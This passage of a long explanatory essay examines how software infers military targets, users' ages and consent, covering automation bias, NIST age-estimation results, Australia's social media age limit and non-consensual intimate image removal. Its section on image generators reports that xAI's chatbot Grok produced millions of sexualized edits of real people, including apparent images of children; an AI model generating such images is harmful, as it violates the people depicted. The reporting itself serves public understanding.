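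The remedy is fairly simple, at least for buildings. Software can record when a person last confirmed what a building was for, and keep the building off the target list if that date is too old or if newer images show a change. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated data was itself a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. That seems right if the reports are accurate, since the evidence was visible on Google Earth nine years before the strike.

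### What human reviewers catch

Armies usually respond to such worries by saying that a person makes the final decision. That was reportedly true of Lavender and certainly true in Kabul, so it matters how often reviewers notice that a machine is wrong.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only their instruments. When the aid failed to point out a problem, participants with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. They also followed the aid's wrong recommendations about two-thirds of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted them. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

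Colin Holbrook and colleagues came closer to the military case in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one without its mark and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave them advice, which was in fact random. When it disagreed with them, people changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level of chance. They were untrained volunteers relying only on memory, so it was understandable that they deferred to a machine that might have been more accurate. A professional analyst can request another image, but an officer with 20 seconds per name and no access to the raw intelligence is in much the same position as the volunteers.

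A fairly accurate machine's remaining mistakes are also harder to notice because they are rare. Someone who reviews a list that is 99% right is looking for one error in every hundred entries. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for particular objects. The searchers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

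Human review can still be useful. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to help on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. Recognizing military objects may have been such a task at the time. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The same article mentions an experimental Air Force system that was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. A reviewer who trusted that confidence score would have done better without it. Vision models have improved a great deal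 since then, so they make fewer mistakes in identifying what is in an image, but this doesn't correct mistakes in the records.

Extra time didn't help the Kabul crew, because everyone was watching the same car with the same tip in mind. The Air Force inspector general who investigated the strike blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, among other things, and recommended assigning someone to argue against the team's interpretation. Calling Ahmadi's employer would probably have helped more than another eight hours of video, but the crew would have needed to know who he was first.

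An army could measure how well its reviewers catch errors. Airport security software already inserts fake images of guns and bombs into X-ray pictures of real luggage, and supervisors can see how many each screener catches. A targeting office could likewise add files it knows to be wrong, such as a clinic that an old entry lists as a barracks, or a man who bought a militant's second-hand phone, and count how many its reviewers reject before any reaches a pilot. It would also need to record which real strikes relied on AI. When journalists asked about one airstrike, a US military spokesperson replied that there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

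## Minors: estimating age from faces and behaviour

Minors are easier to identify than civilians because a birth certificate usually establishes a person's age. But websites and apps rarely have their users' birth certificates, so many estimate age from users' faces or online behaviour.

### Legal age, apparent age and maturity

A person's legal age is counted from their date of birth, their apparent age is how old they look, and their maturity is their ability to understand a decision and cope with its consequences. Lawmakers who set age limits usually care about maturity, but the three can differ. A 15-year-old can look 19 and have the judgement of a typical 12-year-old.

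English law has a test for maturity itself. Victoria Gillick challenged government guidance that let doctors give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without their parents' knowledge. The House of Lords ruled against her in 1985 by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that parents lose the right to decide on a treatment once the child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to grasp fully what it involves. Australia's High Court adopted the same test in 1992.

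A doctor applies the Gillick test by talking to the child, and the result holds for only one decision. The same 13-year-old may be competent to agree to a filling but not to heart surgery, so a single maturity score could not replace the conversation.

A platform that uses faces to enforce a minimum age of 16 relies on appearance as a proxy for age and on age as a proxy for maturity. Better cameras can improve only the age estimate. Legislators still have good reasons to set an age limit, since testing every applicant's maturity would be slow and intrusive, and people would dispute the results. Errors in estimating age from faces don't make up for the crudeness of that limit. Children who reach puberty early tend to look older, but there is little reason to think they handle strangers online any better. In images of abuse, where nobody can ask the child for a document, appearance may be the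 only evidence of age.

### Documents, faces and behaviour

In a document check, software or a person reads the date of birth on a passport or driving licence and compares the photograph with the user's face. Other checks rely on an organization that already knows the person's age, such as a bank or a mobile network. According to *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026), the British regulator Ofcom listed several such checks and facial age estimation in January 2025 as capable of being highly effective, and ruled that a typed date of birth is not. Ofcom was concerned with separating adults from children, and the same checks are less useful at 16, when few people have a credit card and many have no driving licence or passport.

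A facial age estimator first finds the face in the picture, and a liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. A trained model then estimates the person's age, and the service compares the estimate with its threshold.

Behavioural inference estimates age from what people write and do on their accounts. *Australia set to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, Bloomberg reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Meta's AI scans posts, bios and captions for clues such as birthday parties or school grades. A caption about turning 13 is almost as informative as a date of birth if the account holder means themselves. But parents post about their children's birthdays, and teachers mention school grades more often than most pupils do.

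Estimating age from behaviour takes time, because a new account has no history. eSafety found in March 2026 that some platforms' models needed months to flag an account with high confidence. Other platforms used very few signals, or hadn't applied their existing models to the new age limit.

Chatbots have adopted the same approach. OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its model uses how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and what age they have stated. People get a more restricted version if the model classifies them as under 18 or cannot classify them with confidence. Adults can remove the restrictions by verifying their age with a selfie or an identity document.

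OpenAI's default is a presumption rule, like the one that protects civilians. Applying it does less harm here, since an adult mistaken for a child loses some features until they prove their age. Such mistakes are probably common, because a 17-year-old pupil and a 19-year-old student who ask for calculus help in the evening leave very similar usage records. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users are minors, and a model catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. Out of 1,000 users, it flags 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people in the restricted version are adults.

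### NIST's evaluation of facial age estimation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest public test of facial age estimation. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran six algorithms on about 11 million photographs from four government collections: visa pictures from American consulates in Mexico, police mugshots, portraits from immigration offices and webcam pictures from border crossings. NIST has kept the test open, and the August 2025 edition of the report covers 33 algorithms.

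The report's primary accuracy measure is mean absolute error. If *aₖ* is the true age of the person in photograph *k*, *âₖ* is the estimate and *N* is the number of photographs, then

mean absolute error = (1/*N*) Σ |*âₖ* − *aₖ*|.

On the visa photographs, the lowest error was 4.3 years in 2014 and 3.1 years in 2024. The best algorithms in the 2025 edition had errors of about 2 years on mugshots of people aged 18 to 24. Errors are smaller for young children, whose faces change quickly. The most accurate algorithm was off by an average of 0.34 years for babies under one and 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. A limit of 16 is still hard to enforce, because a two-year error can make a 14-year-old appear to be 16. According to Rijo, Ofcom has acknowledged that far fewer products can distinguish those two ages than can distinguish adults from children.

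Image quality affects some algorithms much more than others. For 18- to 24-year-olds, the 2025 algorithm from Yoti, a British company, had a mean error of 2.4 years on mugshots, 3.3 on immigration portraits and 4.3 on border webcam pictures. The French company Idemia's 2025 algorithm had errors of 2.4, 2.6 and 2.7 years on the same three sets. A service whose users have cheap cameras might therefore choose a different algorithm from one that controls the lighting.

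Most algorithms are also less accurate for women and girls. In one test on immigration portraits, Yoti's algorithm passed 0.8% of boys aged 14 to 17 as 25 or older, but 5.6% of girls. A few algorithms showed the opposite pattern. NIST also compares results across six regions of birth, which it uses as a proxy for ethnicity. An early algorithm from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology passed 6% of 17-year-old men born in eastern Europe as 25 or older, and 84% of those born in West Africa. In the company's next version, nine months later, the figure for West Africa was down to 10%, but for East Asia it was still 37%.

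In these tests, the bias made the girls and the West African teenagers more likely to be wrongly let in, so a law meant to protect children would protect these groups less.

### Why average error is the wrong measure

Hanaoka and colleagues warn that mean absolute error is not an appropriate measure for age verification, because it doesn't specifically count large overestimates. An algorithm that estimates every teenager's age as three years too low has the same mean absolute error as one that estimates it as three years too high. With a minimum age of 16, the first would block every 15-year-old and the second would let them all through.

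A shop that chooses the age-estimation algorithm with the smaller average error can end up letting more minors through. On immigration portraits of 18- to 24-year-olds, Neurotechnology's second algorithm had a mean error of 3.2 years, compared with 3.3 for Yoti's. But it passed 16.9% of 17-year-olds as 25 or older, more than twice Yoti's 6.7%.

Shops and websites compensate for errors with a challenge age, which is an age set above the legal limit. Anyone whose estimate falls below it has to prove their age in another way. For a limit of 18, a challenge age of 25 is common. NIST scores such policies with two measures. The first, ineffectiveness, is a weighted share of underage people who get through unchallenged:

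ineffectiveness = Σ *wᵢpᵢFᵢ* / Σ *wᵢpᵢ*,

where *i* runs over the ages below the limit, *wᵢ* is the share of the population aged *i*, *pᵢ* is the chance that a person of that age would try to get through, and *Fᵢ* is the share of them whose estimate reaches the challenge age. NIST assumes that 60% of 17-year-olds would try, and that the chance falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each year younger, to 1.1% at 13. If each year group is the same size, 17-year-olds make up 64% of the score. Hanaoka and colleagues call this model ad hoc and encourage analysts to replace it with local evidence.

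The second measure, inconvenience, is the share of people over the age limit who are asked to prove their age. NIST gives every age from 18 to 71 equal weight. The table shows the results for Yoti's 2025 algorithm, with a perfect estimator's scores in the last column.

| Challenge age | Ineffectiveness | Inconvenience | Inconvenience with perfect estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4.8% | 5.3% | 7.4% |
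| 25 | 1.6% | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.4% | 15.2% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 21.6% | 24.1% |

With a challenge age of 25, a perfect estimator would still challenge everyone aged 18 to 24, or 7 of the 54 year groups (13%). Yoti's figure is lower only because the algorithm overestimated the age of some of these young adults. So the inconvenience comes mostly from the safety margin, and more accurate estimates would reduce it by allowing a smaller margin. On a service whose users are mostly in their early twenties, a challenge age of 25 would require most of them to prove their age.

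### The 2026 results

As of early September 2026, NIST had updated its results several times that year, most recently on 29 July. In February, an algorithm from the American company ROC had the lowest mean error for South Asian women and for West African men and women. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that the same algorithm ranked only 25th on false positives for ages 17 to 22, which illustrates NIST's warning about averages.

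Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that newer algorithms had smaller errors and smaller gaps between groups in the May results. The German company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate for a challenge age of 25, at 1.7%. This can't be the same measure as the 2025 ineffectiveness scores, because several of those were already below 0.5%. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, notes that the rankings change with demographic group, image resolution, threshold and the weight given to each age.

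For social media, the most relevant category is ages 13 to 16. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reports that in August 2025 Yoti had the lowest mean error for this group, at about 2 years, while the tenth-best vendor's was 3.86 years. The vendors' trade association objected that NIST's photographs differ in quality from those that services receive. The objection has some merit. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* gives a mean error of 1.71 years for a newer Yoti algorithm on sharper mugshots, which the company's chief executive considers the closest match to phone selfies. But that figure is for white men aged 18 to 30, and most algorithms have larger errors for women.

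### What an error of two and a half years does

A simple model shows how much errors of this size matter. Suppose that estimates are right on average and the errors are normally distributed, with a mean absolute error of 2.5 years. The standard deviation is then the mean absolute error times √(π/2), or about 3.1 years. A person who has just turned 15 passes a threshold of 16 if their age is overestimated by at least one year, or 0.32 standard deviations. The chance of that is 37%. The same calculation gives the following shares for people who have just reached other ages.

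| True age | Estimated at 16 or over | Estimated at 19 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 17% | 3% |
| 14 | 26% | 6% |
| 15 | 37% | 10% |
| 17 | 63% | 26% |
| 18 | 74% | 37% |
| 20 | 90% | 63% |
| 25 | nearly 100% | 97% |

Raising the threshold from 16 to a challenge age of 19 reduces the share of 15-year-olds who pass from 37% to 10%. It also increases the share of 17-year-olds who are stopped, even though they are entitled to an account, from 37% to 74%.

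Even with more accurate models, many 15-year-olds would pass an age check set at 16, because the gap between 15 and 16 is small compared with the differences between teenagers' faces. With a mean error of 1.71 years, 32% of 15-year-olds would pass. With a mean error of one year, half the lowest error achieved for 13- to 16-year-olds as of August 2025, 21% would.

Even so, the model probably underestimates the errors of real systems. If errors are as likely to be too high as too low, nobody under 16 can have more than a 50% chance of passing a threshold of 16. In the Australian government's technology trial, the tested systems passed 59% of 14-year-olds, so they must have tended to overestimate these children's ages. With the spread assumed here, the average overestimate would have to be two to three years. A vendor could correct such a bias by recalibrating its system on photographs of teenagers,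 but collections of children's faces are small.

### Repeated attempts

NIST applied its tests to stored photographs and didn't measure what happens when people can try again. If each attempt has a chance *p* of passing a child, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 15-year-old who faces a challenge age of 19 has about a 10% chance of passing on each attempt (*p* ≈ 0.1). The chance of passing at least once would rise to 41% with five attempts and 72% with twelve. By this calculation, some platforms lost most of the benefit of a strict threshold by allowing ten or more attempts.

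Part of the error in an age estimate recurs across pictures of the same person, and part changes with each picture. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, and NIST ran its algorithms on 1,991 of his pictures. All six of the original algorithms overestimated his age in nearly every picture, typically by about five years, and this often persisted for the whole period. The estimates also varied from day to day, and in a separate video they changed between frames even while the subject sat almost still.

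Suppose the recurring part of the error accounts for 80% of the variance. The 15-year-old still has a 10% chance of passing on the first attempt, but the chance of passing at least once is now 21% with five attempts and 28% with twelve. If the whole error recurred, the chance would stay at 10% however often the child tried.

When a check's errors are correlated across attempts, retries let fewer children through, but a second check also catches fewer of those who passed the first. In the 80% example, a child who has passed once would pass the same check again 56% of the time, compared with 10% if the attempts were independent. This correlation is why eSafety's Jo could pass a face check twice. Capping attempts mainly stops children who would eventually pass because of a lucky picture. A child who looks 20 passes on the first attempt, and only a different kind of evidence, such as a bank check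 or a document, is likely to reveal the mistake.

### Australia: never checked or misjudged

Platforms across Australia use these methods to enforce the country's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. eSafety's guidance draws on the technology trial, which found facial age estimation particularly effective for confirming that someone is well above or below the age limit. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, and more than 300,000 others by early March 2026.

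Those are counts of accounts, and one child may have several, some long abandoned. eSafety also surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 in January and February. The share whose child had an account on at least one platform had fallen from 49.7% to 31.3%. But about seven in ten children who had used Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the law took effect still had their accounts there, as did about half of those who had used YouTube.

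When eSafety asked parents why their child still had an account, the most common answer, given by 66.8%, was that the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age. This figure may be inaccurate, since parents don't see everything their children do online and the survey came within two months of the start date. But it suggests that most of the children who kept their accounts did so without having to fool an age estimator.

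Deciding what to fix depends on whether children keep their accounts because the platform never checked them or because it misjudged their age. Suppose 1,000 children under 16 have accounts, and a platform checks half of them and wrongly passes 37% of those as 16 or older. Then 500 unchecked children and 185 misjudged ones keep their accounts, for a total of 685, which is close to what parents reported.

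| | 37% of checked children pass | 10% of checked children pass |
|---|---|---|
| Platform checks half | 685 keep accounts | 550 keep accounts |
| Platform checks everyone | 370 keep accounts | 100 keep accounts |

In this example, checking everyone with the mediocre test removes more children than checking half of them with the better one. eSafety found that most platforms had no independent age check at or near sign-up. It gives the example of Jordan, a 13-year-old who opens an account just by typing in a date of birth and then goes weeks without an age check.

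Later evidence supports this. Stanciuc reports that Meta had removed access to more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by August, while data published that month showed that teenagers' use of TikTok had fallen by one percentage point. The figures don't contradict each other, because they concern different companies, but the fall in TikTok use is closer to what the law was meant to change, and it is tiny. In June the government had said it was considering a stronger law, after evidence that young children were still on social media.

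### The court cases

eSafety had not filed its planned lawsuit against the platforms by 20 October, but according to Stanciuc, it was using new evidence-gathering powers to prepare the case. The maximum penalty is 49.5 million Australian dollars. To prove a breach, eSafety has to show that the company failed to take reasonable steps, and finding children on the platform isn't enough. eSafety expects the courts to judge what is reasonable partly by what is technically feasible.

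The difference between children whose age was never checked and children whose age was misjudged has some legal weight. A platform that used a good estimator and still misjudged some 15-year-olds could argue that nobody can do much better with faces. It would be harder to defend leaving an account unchecked for months, especially if the company already had a model that could have flagged it.

The High Court has heard two challenges to the law. *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that the Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, argued that the law deprives young people of their implied constitutional freedom of political communication. Reddit also raised privacy and political expression, and objected to being included among the restricted platforms. Its lawyer called the ban "ill thought out", according to AsiaOne's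 *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026).

Noah Jones, one of the original plaintiffs, was 15 when the group filed its case. He had turned 16 by the hearing in November 2026, so the ban no longer applied to him. His mother told reporters that she wanted him to learn to identify dangers online for himself. Her complaint is about maturity, so even a perfectly accurate age check wouldn't resolve it.

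### What layered checks cost

eSafety wants platforms to use successive checks, so that confidence in a user's age builds up from several kinds of evidence. A face estimate close to the limit might lead to a request for a document, for example, which works only if people with borderline estimates can prove their age.

Many 17-year-olds can't do so easily. In the model above, a threshold of 16 sends 375 of every 1,000 17-year-olds to a second check, and a threshold of 19 sends 738. If a fifth of those sent to the second check have no suitable document or refuse to upload one, the stricter threshold locks out about 73 more. It also stops about 274 more of every 1,000 15-year-olds at the first check. If we consider only these two ages and the groups are equally large, the stricter threshold is worthwhile unless wrongly excluding a 17-year-old is nearly four times as bad as wrongly admitting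 a 15-year-old. A gambling site could easily justify the stricter threshold on this basis, but the choice would be close for a service that teenagers use to find help.

Documents also create a privacy risk that a face estimate can avoid. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that age estimation needs only one picture, which a service can delete immediately, whereas face recognition has to compare a picture with a stored one. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. A contractor had been using such photographs to review appeals about age, so those at risk included adults trying to correct a machine's mistake. Australian law forbids platforms from accepting only government ID as proof of age, which protects people without documents but makes platforms rely more on weaker evidence.

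Behavioural inference requires no documents, but the platform has to analyse the posts of all its users, most of them adults, to find the children. People who already let a platform use their posts for advertising may not notice much difference. The intrusion is more serious in a chatbot, where people discuss their health and relationships believing that nobody is assessing them.

Meta would prefer a single age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, and some platforms already use the age range that Apple's system supplies. One good check could then replace many separate ones, so fewer companies would hold copies of users' passports. The arrangement would also benefit Meta by shifting much of the work to Apple and Google. But if a child's phone had the wrong age, every app would receive it, and a tablet shared by a family has no single correct age. Platforms would still need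 a way to detect when the signal doesn't match the user, and an independent second check for those users.

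## Consent: images, clicks and machine-readable signals

Consent is harder to verify than age. A child who gives a false age still has a birth certificate, so a better-informed checker could find the real one, but consent often leaves no record. When a record does exist, such as a ticked box, it usually comes from the party that wanted the permission.

### What valid consent requires

Consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. It has roughly five requirements.

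- Competence: the person can understand the decision, which is why a child's agreement to a sexual image doesn't count.
- Information: the person knows what they are agreeing to.
- Freedom from pressure: nobody obtained the agreement through threats or by abusing power over the person.
- Scope: the permission covers particular acts by particular people. Letting a partner keep a photograph doesn't let him publish it.
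- Withdrawal: the person can end the permission, at least for acts that haven't happened yet.

In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) treats it as an open question exactly how informed, free and competent a person must be to give valid consent. Philosophers also disagree about what consent is. On the mental state view, people consent by forming an attitude, such as a decision to waive a right, and telling someone only reports that they have consented. On the behavioural view, they must also communicate that attitude, or at least try to.

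*Overview on the metaphysics of consent* (2019) describes one case in favour of the mental view, in which a willing sexual partner who isn't fluent in the language accidentally uses words that suggest refusal. In *Defective Normative Powers* (2022), Renzo adds that if consent required the other person to understand the message, a spam filter could stop someone from lending a bicycle by email. Dougherty has argued for the behavioural view by comparing consent with promising, which requires communication. His opponents compare consent with abandoning property, which they think a person can do in thought alone. Renzo objects that each comparison assumes the view it is meant to support.

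The dispute matters less for machine detection than one might expect, because the behavioural view, as Renzo defines it, requires both the attitude and its communication. An accidental click therefore isn't consent on either view.

### Two identical images

Suppose a woman posts a nude photograph of herself on a page for paying subscribers, and a subscriber copies it to a public forum. The two uploads contain the same pixels, so a classifier that uses only the image must block both or allow both. A nudity detector would flag both, but no improvement in image recognition could determine which upload she had permitted.

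The difference is in the file's history. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, point out that consent can fail when someone makes an image, obtains it or passes it on. Someone who uses a hidden camera violates consent by making the image, whereas the subscriber violated it only by passing the image on.

The text posted with an image sometimes reveals that it was shared without consent. *Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online* (2025) describes Reddit posts with captions such as "She doesn't know I'm posting this", even though Reddit requires consent. Other posts asked for help identifying the person shown, or mentioned leaks and hacking. The researchers trained a classifier to find more posts like these. Such a caption is strong evidence of a violation, but its absence is very weak evidence of consent, because an uploader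 who wants the image to stay online can leave the caption blank.

*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) explains that consent is never at issue in sexual images of children, so platforms can check uploads against databases of known illegal images. Sexual images of adults are harder to classify because the same picture can be lawful on one page and abusive on another.

### Complaints and hash matching

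Software can't tell from the pixels whether the person shown consented, so many systems wait for that person to report the image. With StopNCII, a free service from the British charity SWGfL, the person selects the image on their own device, which calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, and sends only that. Participating platforms calculate hashes of new uploads and can block any that match. SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* lists 17 partner platforms as of late 2025, including Facebook, TikTok, X and OnlyFans.

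For photographs, the service uses PDQ, a 256-bit hash that Meta developed. Similar pictures have hashes that differ in only a few bits, and a common rule treats two pictures as the same if at most 31 bits differ. A resized copy will usually match, but cropping or mirroring can prevent a match. The method also requires the victim to have the file, and someone filmed by a hidden camera may not have it.

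Hash matching turns a person's refusal into a block on a file, without recording where the refusal applies. When a woman reports a photograph leaked to a forum, the hash of that copy matches the photograph on her own page. If platforms blocked every match without review, her report would also stop her from posting the picture where she wants it.

Since 19 May 2026, the American Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any known identical copies. The FTC, the consumer protection agency that enforces this duty, can seek $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). To make a request through the form on Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* page, for example, a complainant provides only a signature, contact details, the location of the image and a good-faith statement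 that it appeared without consent. None of these proves that the complainant is the person shown, or that the person refused consent.

Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, checked 16 platforms and app stores in the week before the deadline and found a way to report such images on all but Apple's. TikTok's form lets people remove explicit deepfakes whether or not the person shown consented, so the company doesn't have to determine consent, which it can't do, and only has to judge whether an image is an explicit deepfake, which it often can. The FTC sent warnings to 12 "nudify" services, which remove the clothes from people in photographs, because they appeared to offer victims no removal process. According to ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), by July the Justice Department had brought a criminal case involving websites that allegedly published such images and had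 seized the sites' domain names.

### Slow removal and false complaints

Before the Act, Li and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others within three weeks. X evidently had a stronger reason to comply with copyright law than to enforce its own policy on nudity. But copyright is a poor proxy for consent, since it normally belongs to the photographer, who may be the abuser.

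The audit also illustrates the opposite risk, that a platform will act on a false complaint. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), the researchers posed as the fictional people in the pictures, and X took down 25 images at their request.

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Indicator that the Act's short deadline, large fines and immunity for wrongful removals created a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. She worries about malicious complaints against trans people and against sex workers whose images are consensual.

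A platform can hide an image as soon as someone complains about it, or leave it up until the complaint has been reviewed. Suppose it receives 1,000 complaints, 900 of them genuine, and each review takes a week. Hiding first takes 100 legitimate images offline for a week, while reviewing first leaves 900 abusive ones up for a week. Hiding first is better unless a week of wrongful removal does more than nine times as much harm as a week of abuse, which is hard to believe for most images. If a harassment campaign meant that only 100 of the complaints were genuine, hiding first would be better only if the abuse did more than nine times as much harm as the removal. That may often be true, but it is less obvious when each removal costs a performer her income.

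Li and colleagues expect most of the harm to occur in the first days after an image appears, which is another reason to hide it quickly and then decide more carefully whether to restore it. The Act rightly requires quick removal, but it has no equivalent of the counter-notice that lets an uploader contest a copyright claim, so a platform has little reason to restore a wrongly removed image. The share of false complaints is unknown, partly because the Act doesn't require platforms to publish figures (Techdirt, 2026).

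### Declarations and identity checks

Some platforms ask for evidence of consent before publishing an image. In the simplest version, the uploader ticks a box to confirm that everyone shown has agreed. The platform then publishes the image on the word of the uploader, who has the most to gain from lying.

A stronger method is an identity check, in which the performer supplies an identity document, a selfie and a signed release, and the platform compares them with the video. A September 2025 settlement with the FTC requires Aylo, which owns Pornhub, to verify that the people in its videos are adults who consented to both the sex and the publication.

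Such checks can establish who signed and how old they were, but they are much weaker at showing whether the person was properly informed or was pressured. The operators of the American website GirlsDoPorn had signed contracts from adult women, but had told them that the videos would go to private collectors abroad and never appear online. The operators' documents would have passed an identity check. In January 2020 a California judge awarded 22 of the women nearly $13 million, and in 2025 a federal court sentenced the site's founder to 27 years in prison for sex trafficking. A platform would have been more likely to discover the fraud if it had contacted each woman without involving the producer and told her exactly where the video would appear.

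### Image generators and the Grok scandal

An image generator can make an intimate picture of someone who has never posed for one, so there is no earlier file to match and no performer to sign a release. Many developers therefore filter requests, using the user's text and any uploaded photograph to decide whether to generate the picture or refuse. Neither input is reliable evidence of whether the person in the photograph agreed.

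In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X had xAI's chatbot Grok edit photographs of real people, often to put them in bikinis or sexual poses. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and estimated that at least 41% were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group used AI to help classify the sample and found 12,995 sexualized images, which implies about 3 million in total. The group's estimate of 23,338 sexualized images of children corresponds to only about 101 pictures in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

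For these figures, the group counted pictures showing sexual positions, underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. It didn't examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, and some of the originals may already have shown swimwear. The number of violations among adults was probably enormous, but nobody has measured it.

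X restricted the feature on 14 January, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app could still undress people in images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images remained on the platform. Among other services, 70% of 155 face-swapping services complied with requests to put a face on a nude body, according to a test cited in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026).

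A developer can block all requests for images that undress a real person. The filter then doesn't need to detect consent, but it wrongly refuses the few people who want such a picture of themselves. That seems a minor drawback, though the filter still has to determine whether a picture shows a real person. Mai and colleagues find no agreed standard for how closely a generated face must resemble someone before that person counts as identifiable.

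Legislators must also choose a proxy. Texas prohibits systems intended solely to produce illegal sexual images, so its law does not cover general-purpose tools. Minnesota prohibits any service that lets users nudify an identifiable person, whatever its purpose. xAI has sued to block the Minnesota law, and Masnick, a critic of both xAI and nudification apps, thinks the law is far too broad. A European Union ban on nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce its existing ones.

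Software can also ask the person for consent. OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in September 2025, let users record their own face and voice, choose who could use them in videos and later revoke permission. These settings capture the scope and withdrawal of consent much better than a filter does, but only for people who have registered.

### What a click on a cookie banner records

European data protection law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Websites that want to track visitors usually try to meet this standard with a banner. The site stores each visitor's click as a yes or no, so researchers can change the banner's design and measure how many answers change.

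*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five most common consent tools. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions of explicit consent, refusal as easy as acceptance and no pre-ticked boxes. In a second study, 40 people saw different designs as they browsed. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points, and putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

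If 100 people met both versions of the banner, at least 22 of them would therefore accept one and not the other. The stored record would show the same yes for them as for people who would have accepted either version. The sample was small, but a larger field study, *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), also found that a notice's design affected acceptance. Christine Utz and colleagues varied the notices on a German website for more than 80,000 visitors. More people accepted tracking when the choice was a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. The researchers estimated that if websites left every box unticked and asked about each purpose, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party tracking.

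A low rate suggests that the high acceptance rates on most websites owe more to design and impatience than to a considered wish to be tracked. It doesn't prove that the other 99.9% object, since many people ignore any banner. The click mainly fails to meet the requirements that consent be informed and free from pressure, although the pressure here is only inconvenience.

### Signals addressed to machines

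A person could avoid most banners by stating a preference once, in a form that every website's software can read. Global Privacy Control has the browser send a single bit with each request to signal that the user doesn't want websites to sell or share their data. California treats the bit as a legally valid opt-out. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims, including one that it had ignored the signal. From January 2027, browsers must offer Californians a setting that sends such a signal.

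The older signal, robots.txt, dates from 1994. It is a text file in which a website lists the crawlers (programs that download pages automatically) that should stay away from some or all of its pages. Compliance is voluntary, and crawlers treat a website without the file as open. The file records the wishes of whoever runs the website, but not those of a photographer whose pictures appear on somebody else's site or of a person shown in them.

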